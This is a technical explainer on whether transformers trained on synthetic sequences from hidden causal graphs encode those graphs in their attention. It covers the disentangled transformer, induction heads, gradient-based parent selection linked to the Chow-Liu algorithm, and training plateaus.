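# Reading hidden causal graphs from the attention of transformers trained on structured sequences

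## Hidden graphs, attention and what it means to read one from the other

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words, word fragments or any other symbols from a fixed alphabet) and predicts what comes next. Its main component, attention, lets each position draw information from earlier positions, using numerical weights that researchers can inspect. On ordinary text, it is hard to check whether these weights reflect the structure of the data, because nobody knows all the dependencies behind an English sentence. Some researchers therefore create their own data. They choose a graph that fixes which earlier tokens each token depends on, generate sequences from it, train a transformer on the sequences without showing it the graph, and then compare the graph with the attention weights.

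Known graphs let researchers check whether a method of interpreting models gives the right answer. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) observe in *Sparse Transformer* that the field otherwise lacks reliable ground truth. Indirect scores are a weak substitute. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a standard score for proposed mechanisms sometimes ranked an altered version above the known mechanism, although the altered version reproduced less of the model's behaviour. However, models trained on hand-made tasks never process natural language, and it is unclear how far the findings transfer.

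### A graph over five tokens

The simplest example comes from *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024). Token 1 depends on nothing, tokens 2 and 3 each depend on token 1, token 4 depends on token 2, and token 5 depends on token 3. Drawing an arrow from each token to those that depend on it gives a small tree with two branches, one from 1 through 2 to 4 and the other from 1 through 3 to 5. This graph is hidden because the model receives only the tokens. Token 1 is the parent of tokens 2 and 3, and it is a root because it has no parent. The adjacency matrix records the graph as a table, with a 1 wherever the column's token is the parent of the row's token.

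| Token | Parent 1 | Parent 2 | Parent 3 | Parent 4 | Parent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second ingredient is the transition rule π, which gives the probability of each token given its parent's token. With an alphabet of two letters, A and B, a rule might give each token a 0.9 chance of repeating its parent's letter and a 0.1 chance of switching. A Markov chain is a random sequence in which each token, given the one just before it, is independent of all earlier tokens. Its graph is a single line, so under this rule an A is followed by another A with probability 0.9. Over a long run, half the letters are A and half are B, and these proportions are called the chain's stationary distribution.

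To make a training sequence, Nichani and colleagues draw a new rule π, sample each root from the rule's stationary distribution, and sample every other token from π given its parent. They then append one more token, chosen uniformly at random, and train the model to predict what π would produce after it. Because π changes with every sequence, the model has to estimate it from that sequence's tokens. The graph stays the same, so the model can learn it during training. In this literature, "causal" means only that the generator sampled a token from its parents in a known order. The term does not imply anything about interventions in the world.

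### Mutual information and the value of a known order

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero when the two are independent. For two tokens Y and Z, it is the average of log₂[p(y,z) / (p(y)p(z))] over the pairs of values they take. Under the two-letter rule, tokens 3 and 5 agree with probability 0.9, so their mutual information is 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2, or about 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to determine token 5.

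Token 5 also shares information with tokens that are not its parent: 0.32 bits with token 1, 0.20 with token 2 and 0.12 with token 4. Every pair of tokens in this tree is dependent, so dependence alone does not imply an edge. The parent still shares the most information with token 5 because of the data processing inequality: if Z depends on W only through Y, then W cannot carry more information about Z than Y does.

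The comparison works only if the rule stays fixed during measurement. Suppose half the sequences follow the 0.9 rule and the other half its mirror image, in which a token repeats its parent's letter with probability 0.1. In the pooled data, token 5 agrees with its parent exactly half the time, and their mutual information is zero. But two switches cancel out, so token 5 agrees with its grandparent, token 1, in 82% of cases under either rule, and token 1 would look like the parent in the pooled counts. Nichani and colleagues therefore use mutual information conditional on π, computing it for each rule separately and then averaging.

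Picking the best-scoring earlier token is far easier than causal discovery in general, which infers a directed graph from observations with no order given. Shojaie and Chen (2024), in *Learning Directed Acyclic Graphs From Partial Orderings*, name two obstacles to the general problem. First, observations alone may not determine the direction of an edge. For example, if Y repeats X's letter with probability 0.9, the joint frequencies are the same as if X repeated Y's. Second, the search is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. A valid ordering of the variables removes both obstacles, because it gives the direction of each edge and leaves only the choice of each variable's parents from the earlier ones. *Causal Ordering for Structure Learning from Time Series* (2025) likewise notes that searching over all directed acyclic graphs (those whose arrows never lead back to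 their start) is NP-hard, while finding the best graph under a given ordering is not.

Five tokens admit 29,281 directed acyclic graphs, of which 1,024 respect a given order, and only 120 of those give each token at most one parent. In this last case, the graph can be found by computing each token's mutual information with every earlier token. A token is a root if all the values are zero; otherwise, its parent is the earlier token with the largest value. Nichani and colleagues identify this as a special case of the Chow-Liu algorithm, a classical method for fitting trees to data. Shojaie and Chen point out that complete orderings are rarely available in practice. Token sequences come with one, so a transformer's success on them is evidence that it can pick parents but not that it can orient edges.

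### What an attention head computes

A transformer stores a vector, or list of numbers, for each position in the sequence. At first, this vector encodes the token and its position. An attention head uses these vectors in four steps.

1. It computes a score for each pair of positions i and j by multiplying the vector at i, a trained matrix A and the vector at j.
2. A mask sets the score to minus infinity wherever j comes after i, so that no position can draw on its future.
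3. Softmax exponentiates the scores in each row and divides by the row's total, which leaves non-negative numbers that sum to one.
4. Each position receives the average of the vectors at its own and earlier positions, weighted by those numbers.

In one line, with the vectors as the rows of X, the head's output is softmax(mask(XAXᵀ))X.

Suppose the score is 2 wherever the five-token adjacency matrix has a 1, and 0 elsewhere. In row 5 the exponentials are 1, 1, 7.39, 1 and 1, so token 5 puts 0.65 of its attention on token 3 and 0.09 on each of the other tokens, including itself. Token 4 puts 0.71 on its parent because its row has fewer positions. If the score is 5 instead of 2, token 5 puts 0.97 on its parent, and the head's output at that position is very nearly a copy of token 3's vector. The mask allows attention only on and below the diagonal. This builds the known order into the architecture,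 since every 1 in the adjacency matrix lies below the diagonal.

The calculation involves attention weights and an attention pattern, which are easy to confuse. The weights are the trained parameters and stay fixed after training. Here they are the matrix A, which ordinary transformers store as the product of a "query" and a "key" matrix. The pattern is the table of normalised scores that the head produces on a given input. Papers use these terms differently. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) uses "attention weights" for the pattern, while *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) calls the trained matrix "the attention matrix" and the pattern "the attention".

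If the scores depend only on positions, every sequence of the same length gives the same pattern, but if they depend on tokens, the pattern changes with the tokens. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that scores in later layers also depend on what earlier heads have written into the vectors, which is a further source of variation between inputs.

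### The disentangled transformer

In an ordinary transformer, it is hard to tell which part of a weight matrix deals with tokens and which with positions. The model adds a token vector to a position vector, and each head then adds its output to this running total, called the residual stream, so different kinds of information can overlap in the same numbers. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) kept them apart by appending each head's output to the vector, which gives every variable its own coordinates. Nichani and colleagues adapted this idea into the disentangled transformer, which has attention layers but no feed-forward layers (the layers that process each position separately), and proved it equivalent to an ordinary attention-only transformer.

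At the input, each position in this model holds a one-hot code for its token (all zeros except for a single 1) followed by a one-hot code for its position. With 10 possible tokens and 20 positions, the vector has 30 entries and the first-layer weight matrix is 30 by 30. The matrix has four blocks, which pair token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. The score between positions i and j is the sum of one entry from each block. Only the position-position entry does not depend on the tokens, so this 20-by-20 block is the natural place for a fixed graph, and Nichani and colleagues found the adjacency matrix there after training. One first-layer head appends a weighted average of the 30-entry vectors, doubling the vector to 60 entries. The second layer's weight matrix therefore has 16 blocks, each of which still has a definite meaning.

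The later papers *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) and *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) omit this position block. The input vector encodes only the token, and position enters through the distance between i and j. Such a model can store a graph in which the parent always lies two steps back. It has more trouble when every even position depends on the position before it and every odd position is a root, because a first-layer score based only on distance would also favour the preceding position in the odd rows.

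### Induction heads

The best-known circuit in this literature needs two layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random sequences. The head attends to the tokens that came right after earlier occurrences of the current token, and it raises the predicted probability of those tokens. To do this, it relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies each token into the position after it.

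In the prompt A B … A C … A, the earlier head has stored an A alongside both B and C. At the final A, the induction head matches the current token against these stored tokens and attends equally to B and C, so the model predicts each with probability one half. For a Markov chain, the predicted probabilities are the observed frequencies of each continuation, which approach the true transition probabilities as the sequence grows.

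The same circuit handles other graphs if the first layer fetches each token's parent instead of its predecessor. For example, if we add a sixth token to the five-token graph and the sequence is B A A B C A, the tokens whose parent holds an A are token 4, a B, and token 5, a C. The right estimate for what follows the final A is therefore half B and half C. If the first layer fetched the preceding token instead, the circuit would predict A and B, the tokens that come right after the earlier As.

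### What a readout has to settle

A readout is an explicit procedure that turns trained weights or attention patterns into an estimated graph. The obvious one finds the largest entry in each row and takes the token at that position as the parent of the row's token. Applying it requires settling three matters first.

One choice in reading a graph from attention is which layer and head to look at. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) reports a two-layer model whose heads take on separate roles as the loss falls. On a test sequence of eight items shown twice, first-layer attention concentrates on the preceding token, which is the link that the circuit relies on. During the repeat, second-layer attention concentrates seven steps back, on the item that followed the earlier copy. This second pattern is the result of a search, so reading it as a graph of parents would be a mistake. When a layer has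 several heads, one head may have zero weight on a pair simply because another already covers it, as Elhage and colleagues note. Even if attention in the right layer matches the graph, this does not prove that the prediction uses it. Friedman and colleagues caution that analyses of attention patterns have sometimes been misleading.

Roots pose a different problem, because softmax makes every row sum to one and a token without a parent must still attend somewhere. In Nichani and colleagues' solution, a root at position i spreads its attention evenly, with 1/i on each position up to its own. At position 20 each weight is 0.05, too small and even to suggest a parent. At position 2 the weight is 0.5 on each of two positions, and token 1 always puts all its attention on itself. Taking the largest entry would therefore assign parents to roots, and a single cut-off for all rows would treat early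 and late positions differently. The heads in Friedman and colleagues' programs instead attend to a beginning-of-sequence token when nothing matches, and *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* recommends the same token as a neutral place to attend. A readout can then take attention on that token to mean "no parent", provided that the trained heads do use it this way.

Reading a graph directly from the weights is difficult because adding the same constant to every score in a row leaves the attention pattern unchanged. Raw scores are therefore comparable only within a row, and Elhage and colleagues say there is no clearly right way to normalise them across rows. When the graph differs between sequences, fixed weights also cannot hold the graph of each one. D'Angelo and colleagues generate sequences in which every token's parent lies a fixed number of steps back, and they draw that number, the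 lag, afresh for each sequence. In the three-layer transformer they construct, the first layer's position block marks every permitted lag. If the permitted lags are 1, 2 and 3, the weights give three candidate parents for most tokens. Only the third layer's attention pattern, computed on a particular sequence, shows which lag was used to generate it.

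## One parent per token: how gradient descent writes a tree into the first layer

When every training sequence shares the same graph, a transformer can store that graph in its fixed weights. Nichani and colleagues (ICML 2024) studied the simplest such case, in which each token has at most one parent. They found the graph in the weights of small trained networks, set the same weights by hand to explain the predictions, and proved that gradient descent finds such weights under simplifying conditions. In the proof, they also identify the quantity that makes the weight on a true parent grow faster than the weight on any other token.

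### The task and the weights that grow

If no token has more than one parent, the graph consists of one or more separate trees. Nichani and colleagues fix such a graph over T positions and draw a new transition rule for each sequence. For an alphabet of S letters, the rule is a table with S rows, each listing the probabilities of a child's letter given one parent letter. They draw every row independently from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities. Its parameter α controls how even the lists are. Their main experiment uses ten letters and α = 0.1, so one or two letters have most of the probability in a typical row. They choose the final token uniformly, so the network is tested during training on rare letters as often as on common ones.

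The network is a two-layer disentangled transformer with one head per layer. Every weight starts at zero, and training runs for 2¹⁷ (131,072) steps of gradient descent on batches of 1,024 sequences of 20 tokens. In the main figure, each token at an even position depends on the token just before it, and tokens at odd positions are roots, as in a prompt that lists inputs, each followed by its label.

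The network has 5,700 weights. All of them stay small except for 600, which lie in three blocks.

| Weights | Size | Block that grows | Form it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-layer attention | 30 × 30 | Position with position (20 × 20) | Adjacency matrix of the graph |
| Second-layer attention | 60 × 60 | A token's own letter with the letter that the first layer fetched (10 × 10) | Identity matrix |
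| Output | 10 × 120 | Letters that the second layer averaged (10 × 10) | Identity matrix |

The same blocks grew when the researchers replaced this graph with a Markov chain or a random graph, and the first-layer block again matched the adjacency matrix. The other two blocks do not depend on the graph.

Each sequence contains little evidence about its own rule. A rule has 100 entries, but the main graph has nine parent-child pairs per sequence, since the last token is drawn uniformly and has no parent. In at least 39% of sequences, none of the nine parents holds the final letter, so the sequence contains no example of what should follow it. Evidence about the graph, by contrast, accumulates throughout training.

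### How the three blocks produce a prediction

To explain the trained weights, Nichani and colleagues built a network by hand with the same three blocks. They put a large number β₁ wherever the adjacency matrix has a 1, set the second-layer block to β₂ times the identity matrix, and left all other attention weights at zero.

In the first layer, each token with a parent attends almost entirely to that parent, and the head appends a copy of the parent's vector to the token's own. A root's attention scores are all equal, so the head appends the average of all tokens up to that position. In the second layer, the last position compares its own letter with the letters that the first layer appended. Its score for position i is β₂ times the share of i's first-layer attention that falls on tokens with that letter. This share is about 1 if i's parent holds the letter, about 0 if not, and a fraction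 in between if i is a root.

In the earlier sequence B A A B C A, with the five-token graph and a sixth token to continue, tokens 4 and 5 have parents that hold an A, so their share is 1. Tokens 1, 2 and 3 have a share of 0. Token 6 is a root and averages over all six tokens, three of which are As, so its share is 0.5.

With β₂ = 2, softmax gives tokens 4 and 5 a weight of 0.36 each, token 6 a weight of 0.13 and the other three about 0.05 each. The network adds up the weights by letter and predicts B with probability 0.41, C with 0.36 and A with 0.23. With β₂ = 10, the probabilities are 0.498 each for B and C and less than 0.004 for A.

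As β₂ grows without limit, the prediction becomes the proportion of each letter among tokens whose parent matches the final token:

(number of parent-child pairs with letters s, s′) / (number of parent-child pairs whose parent has letter s),

where s is the final letter and s′ is the letter to predict. This is the natural estimate of the rule from the sequence. Token 1 is a minor exception. It can attend only to itself, so if it holds the final letter it counts as its own child. The same can happen to another early root if every token up to it holds the final letter, but such cases make little difference in a long sequence.

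If the graph is a chain, this network is the induction head described earlier. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the same circuit in another network with two single-head attention layers, where the input alternates between items and labels.

### Why the gradient is largest at the parent

The hand-built network shows that these weights solve the task. To explain why training finds them, Nichani and colleagues simplify the model further. They fix every weight outside the first two blocks at zero, fix the output block at the identity, and train only the T × T position block A₁ and the S × S letter block A₂. The model's prediction is then

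Xᵀ softmax(P X A₂ᵀ x), with P = softmax(mask(A₁)),

where X has one row per token with a one-hot code for its letter, and x is the code for the last token. Training starts with A₁ at zero and A₂ at β₀ times the identity, where β₀ is a very small positive number. If β₀ were exactly zero, the second layer would ignore what the first layer fetched, and A₁ would receive no gradient.

At this starting point, the last position attends almost equally to every token. The prediction is therefore the frequency of each letter in the sequence, whatever the final letter is. Now suppose that position i attends slightly more to position j in the first layer. If j holds the final letter, the second layer gives i slightly more weight, and the predicted probability of the letter at i rises. This helps if the letter at i is more common after the final letter than it is overall, and hurts if it is less common.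 Averaged over sequences and rules, the benefit is proportional to a score for the pair:

g(i, j) = average of [π(letter at i | letter at j) / μ(letter at i)] − 1,

where μ is the stationary distribution of the rule π. The ratio compares how probable the letter at i would be if j were its parent with how common that letter is overall. The score is zero when i and j belong to separate trees, because the letter at j then carries no information about the letter at i.

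If j is the parent of i, the score equals the χ² mutual information between the two tokens. For any two variables Y and Z, this quantity is

I(Y; Z) = Σ p(y,z)² / (p(y) p(z)) − 1,

summed over all pairs of values. Like ordinary mutual information, it is zero when Y and Z are independent. Both measures average a convex function f of the ratio p(y,z) / (p(y)p(z)), weighting each pair of values by p(y)p(z). Ordinary mutual information uses f(r) = r log r, and the χ² version uses f(r) = (r − 1)². For the two-letter rule in which a child repeats its parent's letter with probability 0.9, the χ² information is 0.64 between a token and its parent and 0.41 between a token and its grandparent.

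If j is not the parent, the score is not a mutual information, but Nichani and colleagues can bound it. They write each term of the sum as a product of two factors, one from the rule π and the other from the joint probability of the letters at i and j. A product ab is never larger than (a² + b²)/2, and the two sums of squares, minus one, are both χ² informations. Therefore

g(i, j) ≤ ½ I(i; parent of i) + ½ I(i; j).

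Once the parent's letter is known, a token is independent of every other earlier token, whether that is an ancestor, a sibling or a more distant relative. By the data processing inequality, the token therefore shares less information with any of them than with its parent, so none of them can score as high as the parent. This argument doesn't cover later tokens. In the five-token graph, token 3 shares exactly as much information with its child, token 5, as with its parent, token 1, and only the mask excludes the child.

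The scores do not act on the weights directly, because the entries in each row of A₁ compete through softmax. Write a(i, j) for the current first-layer attention from i to j. Each step of gradient descent changes the entry for (i, j) by an amount proportional to

a(i, j) × [g(i, j) − Σₖ a(i, k) g(i, k)].

An entry rises if its score is above the row's attention-weighted average and falls if it is below. The parent's score is always above the average, so its share of the attention keeps growing, but more slowly as it approaches 1. Every score in a root's row is zero, so the weights barely move and the attention stays close to 1/i on each position.

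### An example with random permutations

The small example below, which is not in Nichani and colleagues' paper, shows how large these scores are. Its numbers come from their formula for g, leaving out an error term that shrinks as sequences get longer.

Suppose there are ten letters, and each sequence has its own random permutation σ of the alphabet. With probability λ = 0.5, a child takes the letter that σ assigns to its parent's letter. Otherwise, it takes one of the ten letters uniformly at random. The letter σ assigns therefore has probability 0.55, and each of the other nine has probability 0.05. All ten letters are equally common overall, so μ is 0.1 for each.

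For a child and its parent, the ratio π/μ is 5.5 with probability 0.55 and 0.5 with probability 0.45. The average is 3.25, and subtracting 1 gives a score of 2.25. With S letters, the score is (S − 1)λ², which is 9λ² for ten letters.

For a child and its grandparent, both copying steps succeed with probability λ² = 0.25, and the child then holds the grandparent's letter with σ applied twice. If the grandparent were the parent, σ would be applied only once. The two results match only if σ leaves the grandparent's letter unchanged. A random permutation of ten letters leaves one letter unchanged on average, so they match one time in ten, the same rate as chance, and the average score is zero. Two siblings also score zero on average, because when both copy successfully they hold the same letter, which fits a parent and child only if σ leaves that letter unchanged.

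Some other relatives score above zero. In the five-token graph, token 2 is a sibling of token 3, the parent of token 5. If tokens 2 and 3 both copy successfully, they both hold σ of token 1's letter. If token 5 also copies successfully, it holds σ of token 2's letter, just as it would if token 2 were its parent. All three copy successfully with probability λ³, and the resulting score is 9λ⁴ = 0.5625.

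The table gives the scores for all the tokens that token 5 can attend to, with the χ² information for comparison.

| Token | Relation to token 5 | Gradient score g | χ² information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Parent | 2.25 | 9λ² = 2.25 |
| 1 | Grandparent | 0 | 9λ⁴ = 0.5625 |
| 2 | Parent's sibling | 0.5625 | 9λ⁶ ≈ 0.14 |
| 4 | Cousin | 0 | 9λ⁸ ≈ 0.04 |
| 5 | Itself | 0 | 9 |

χ² information and the gradient score both rank the parent first, but χ² information puts the grandparent second and the gradient score puts the parent's sibling second. The two measures match only at the true parent, so not every entry of the gradient measures the dependence between two tokens.

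At the start of training, token 5 gives each of the five tokens 0.2 of its attention, so the average score in its row is (2.25 + 0.5625)/5 = 0.5625. The entry for token 3 rises, the entry for token 2 does not change because its score equals the average, and the entries for tokens 1, 4 and 5 fall. As token 3 takes more of the attention, the average rises and the entry for token 2 begins to fall as well.

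### The relation to the Chow-Liu algorithm

In 1968 Chow and Liu published an algorithm that approximates a joint distribution by a tree. It computes the mutual information between every pair of variables, then keeps the loop-free set of edges that connects all the variables and has the largest total mutual information. If the data come from a tree in which every edge joins variables with nonzero mutual information, the algorithm finds the edges but not their directions.

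Nichani and colleagues point out that, when the order is known, the simpler algorithm chooses the same edges by picking the best-scoring earlier token for each token. In the five-token example with the 0.9 rule, the four true edges each have a χ² information of 0.64 and every other pair has at most 0.41, so both methods return the same tree.

Gradient descent finds the same parents without computing a table of mutual information. The mask also lets a token attend to itself, and the two methods treat this pair differently. A token always shares more information with itself than with its parent, so the mutual-information algorithm has to exclude the pair explicitly. In the gradient, a token's score with itself is the sum of the probabilities π(s | s) that a letter repeats, minus 1. This score averages zero if the rules have no general tendency to repeat letters, as with the Dirichlet and permutation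 rules.

If the rules tend to repeat letters, the gradient can favor the token itself over its parent. Suppose every sequence uses the two-letter rule with a 0.9 chance of repeating. A token's score with itself is then 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, which is higher than its parent's score of 0.64. The gradient would at first push each token to attend to itself, and the graph would not appear. If instead half the sequences use this rule and the other half use its mirror image, with a 0.1 chance of repeating, the self-scores of 0.8 and −0.8 cancel, while the parent scores 0.64 under either rule. Counting letters in the pooled data would miss the parent here, as in the earlier example with mirrored rules, but the gradient still favors the parent because it weights each sequence by that sequence's own rule.

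The method is also limited to trees. When a token has several parents, the network needs several heads, and these have to learn to attend to different parents. Nichani and colleagues observed this in experiments but did not prove that training produces it. *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information* (2025) later addressed the problem, using a separate modified measure of mutual information for each head.

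### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem applies to the simplified model with blocks A₁ and A₂ and depends on five assumptions. The first four concern how the generator draws rules, and several of them use a positive constant γ.

- Every probability in every rule is larger than γ/S, so no child letter is impossible or nearly impossible.
- The rows of a rule differ from its stationary distribution by at least a minimum amount (the squared differences sum to at least γ²/S). Otherwise a child would carry almost no trace of its parent.
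- Renaming the letters does not change how likely a rule is.
- Each probability averages 1/S over all rules. This excludes the repeating rules that would make tokens attend to themselves.
- At least a fraction γ of the positions have a parent.

These assumptions allow Nichani and colleagues to strengthen the data processing inequality. Because every letter can follow every other, each additional edge between two tokens reduces their χ² information by a factor of at most 1 − γ. The parent's score must then exceed every other score in its row by at least γ³/(2S). This bound is very conservative. In the permutation example, where γ can be almost 0.5, it guarantees a margin of about 0.006, while the parent's score actually exceeds the next-highest score by 1.69.

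The sequence must also have a large enough effective sequence length, T_eff, which is T divided by the largest number of leaves (tokens without children) in any one tree. T_eff equals T for a Markov chain, which has a single leaf, and for pairs of inputs and labels, since each pair is a tree with one leaf. The five-token tree has two leaves, so with the final token added T_eff is 6/2 = 3. In a balanced binary tree about half the tokens are leaves, so T_eff stays close to 2 however long the sequence is.

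T_eff reflects the amount of independent evidence in a sequence. Tokens in the same tree depend on one another, and the dependence weakens as the number of edges between them grows. A tree with many branches has many tokens close together, so its letters vary together and their frequencies can stay far from the stationary distribution. The proof treats these frequencies as close to the stationary distribution, and the error shrinks roughly as 1/√T_eff.

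Training has two stages. In the first, gradient descent changes only A₁, for a number of steps proportional to T² log T / (η₁β₀), where η₁ is the learning rate. In the second, A₁ stays fixed and gradient descent changes only A₂. The symmetry between letters keeps A₂ equal to a multiple of the identity matrix plus a constant, so only the size of the multiple matters. The multiple grows from β₀ to order log T_eff, which makes the last position attend more strongly to tokens whose parent holds the final letter. The theorem proves that suitable values exist for the learning rates, stopping times and initial β₀.

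If T_eff is larger than some polynomial in 1/γ and S, then every token with a parent in the trained model gives that parent at least 1 − O(1/T) of its first-layer attention, and the loss exceeds the minimum possible loss by at most O(log T / T_eff^(cγ)), where c is a constant. The minimum is the average entropy of the rules, which is the loss of a predictor that knows the rule exactly.

The guarantee about the graph is much stronger than the one about the predictions. The proven bound on the excess loss falls as (log² T / T_eff)^(γ/24), where γ must be less than 1. Even with γ close to 1, halving the bound requires T_eff to grow by a factor of about 17 million, ignoring the logarithm. The bound is this weak because the proof follows A₂ only until e^β, the factor by which matching tokens outweigh the others, is roughly T_eff^(1/12). For a T_eff of one million, this factor is only about 3.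 Trained networks may predict much better than the bound guarantees.

The guarantee for roots is also weaker. The proof shows that a root at position i gives each earlier position 1/i of its attention, with an error of at most order T log T / (√T_eff × i²). When T_eff equals T, this error is smaller than 1/i only for roots later than roughly position √T log T. The theorem therefore does not rule out that an early root appears to have a parent.

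A further theorem covers rules that were not typical during training. If a rule's probabilities are all at least γ/S and a sequence is generated from it with the training graph, then with probability at least 0.99 the prediction for every letter is within order log T / T_eff^(cγ) of the true probability. A network trained on Dirichlet rules should therefore also work on the permutation rules, provided that γ/S is at most 0.05, the probability these rules give to their least likely letters. The network can do this because its first layer stores only the graph and its second layer only compares letters, so neither depends on a particular rule. The result does not extend to a new graph, since the training graph is fixed in the weights.

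### From the theorem to trained networks

The experiments and the theorem concern different training processes, as the following comparison shows.

| | Theorem | Main experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that change | Blocks A₁ and A₂ only | All weights in both attention layers and the output |
| Starting point | A₁ at zero, A₂ at a small multiple of the identity | Everything at zero |
| Order of training | A₁, then A₂ | All weights together |
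| Data | Exact average over all possible sequences | Batches of 1,024 sequences |
| Sequence length | T_eff larger than a polynomial in 1/γ and S | 20 tokens |

Nichani and colleagues narrow one of these gaps by sketching an extension to a finite set of training sequences, in which both stages succeed if the number of sequences is at least of order T_eff log T. In this version, the second stage is one large step on a new set of sequences, because random variation in a finite sample breaks the symmetry between letters that the original proof uses.

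The gap in sequence length is harder to close, partly because of the rules used in the experiments. The theorem requires its first two assumptions to hold for every rule, while Dirichlet rules meet them with probability 0.99 for a suitable γ. With α = 0.1 and ten letters, about half the entries of a typical rule are below 0.001, and the smallest of its 100 entries is usually below 10⁻¹⁵. γ would have to be smaller still, so the theorem would require astronomically long sequences. It therefore does not explain why 20 tokens are enough in practice. The mechanism it describes may still be right, since the scores in the worked examples are far apart even where the guaranteed margin is tiny.

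The researchers also measured recovery on 20 random graphs over 20 positions, with an alphabet of three letters. Each position was a root with probability one half, and otherwise they chose its parent uniformly from the earlier positions. After training, tokens with a parent gave it 0.837 of their first-layer attention on average, with a standard deviation of 0.054 across graphs. Attention spread evenly over the available positions would give the parent about 0.14 on average. The weight on the parent was large at every position. However, the paper reports average attention, not how many edges a readout would identify correctly, and a few tokens could still put their largest weight on the wrong position. The average also includes only tokens that have a parent, so it doesn't measure how often a readout would assign a parent to a root.

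Nichani and colleagues also tested a network closer to an ordinary transformer. It adds its layers' outputs together instead of appending them, and it has a feed-forward layer after the first attention layer. Each letter and each position has a fixed random vector with 30 entries, so the weights no longer have separate blocks for letters and positions. The researchers therefore looked at the first layer's attention pattern, averaged over 1,024 sequences of 20 tokens from a ten-letter alphabet.

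The average pattern was again close to the adjacency matrix. This is evidence that the result does not depend on the disentangled architecture, although the comparison was visual and averaging may hide differences between sequences. In the random graph, the roots (tokens without a parent) seemed to attend to the first token in the sequence instead of spreading their attention evenly as in the theorem. A readout that picks the largest entry in each row would therefore record the first token as the parent of every root.

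## Each token depends on the one before: when the chain appears during training

For a Markov chain, the 1s in the adjacency matrix form a line directly below the diagonal. Nichani and colleagues found this line in the first-layer attention of a fully trained network. The line is missing for much of training, even though the network may already predict better than chance. Researchers reading the graph from attention can therefore succeed or fail on the same network, depending on when in training they do it.

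### From letter frequencies to pair counts

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) give the clearest record of this process in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*. They generated chains of 100 tokens from an alphabet of two or three letters and drew a new transition rule for each chain, with all possible rules equally likely. Their transformer had two attention layers with one head each, no feed-forward layers, and vectors of only 16 entries. Unlike Nichani and colleagues, they trained it to predict every token, not just the last.

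The model's predictions were compared with three simple strategies during training. At first, the model gave every letter the same probability. The loss then fell quickly, and the model predicted each letter according to its frequency in the sequence so far. After a long period with little improvement, the loss fell quickly again as the model began to count pairs of adjacent letters, predicting the next letter from what had followed the current one earlier in the sequence. Ten runs with different random seeds all followed this pattern, although the second drop came at different times.

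By the end of training, the loss was close to that of the best possible predictor. If a letter has occurred N times and B has followed it c times, this predictor gives B a probability of (c + 1)/(N + k), where k is the number of letters. For example, with three letters, if B has followed four of five As, the predictor gives B a probability of 5/8 after an A, compared with an observed frequency of 4/5.

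On a fixed test sequence, both layers also spread their attention evenly at first. By the end of training, each token in the first layer attended to the preceding token, and the last token in the second layer attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of its letter, as in an induction head. The second layer's attention pattern is a poor measure of its training progress because its scores depend on the first layer's output. Edelman and colleagues note that the second layer's weights can be close to their final values while its attention pattern still looks very different from its final form.

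*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) later found the same progression on a larger alphabet, using five letters, sequences of 32 tokens and a rule in which each token depends on the two before it. Both first-layer heads initially attended evenly to all earlier tokens, then settled on the preceding token, and the loss levelled off again. One head later moved to the token two steps back. A readout applied during the second plateau would have found only one of each token's two parents.

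### Why training stalls at a good loss

A model can ignore every token's parent and still have a loss close to the minimum. *Attention with Markov* (Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) shows that for a two-letter chain, the loss from predicting from letter frequencies alone exceeds the minimum by exactly the mutual information between neighbouring tokens. In one of the paper's chains, a 0 becomes a 1 with probability 0.5, and a 1 becomes a 0 with probability 0.8. The loss is 1 bit per token for guessing evenly, 0.961 bits for predicting from frequencies, and 0.893 bits for using the true rule. Because the frequency predictor's loss is within 8% of the minimum, it is hard to tell from the loss that the predictor has missed the graph.

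Varre and colleagues show that training stalls because the gradient almost vanishes at the frequency solution. The size of the remaining improvement does not explain the stall, since gradient descent could still make steady progress. For each weight, the gradient is the average over sequences of the prediction error times the prediction's sensitivity to that weight.

Suppose each letter in a sequence of As and Bs repeats the previous one with probability 0.9, and the model always predicts A with probability 0.5. After an A, the prediction is 0.4 too low, and after a B it is 0.4 too high. If changing a weight has the same effect on the prediction in both cases, the errors cancel and the gradient for that weight is zero. The gradient can be nonzero only for a weight whose effect on the prediction depends on the last letter.

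In the network that Varre and colleagues build by hand to predict by frequency, no single weight can do this. The first-layer heads output zero, and the second layer ignores the part of the vector where their output would appear. Switching on either part alone has no effect while the other is off. Their theorem bounds the size of the gradient at this point by a quantity of order

√c × (average squared error of the counted frequencies) + T√c × e⁻ᶜ,

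where T is the sequence length and c sets the scale of the attention weights. Varre and colleagues state that the first term shrinks exponentially with T. The average squared error of a frequency counted over T tokens actually shrinks only in proportion to 1/T, but the conclusion still holds. If c grows in proportion to T, the first term falls as 1/√T and the second becomes negligible.

The result holds for any alphabet size and for models that count pairs when the data require triples. Edelman and colleagues' theory covered only the first steps of training on a two-letter alphabet. The theorem describes a point that training might reach, but it does not prove that training reaches it or show how long training would stay there. It also requires very long sequences.

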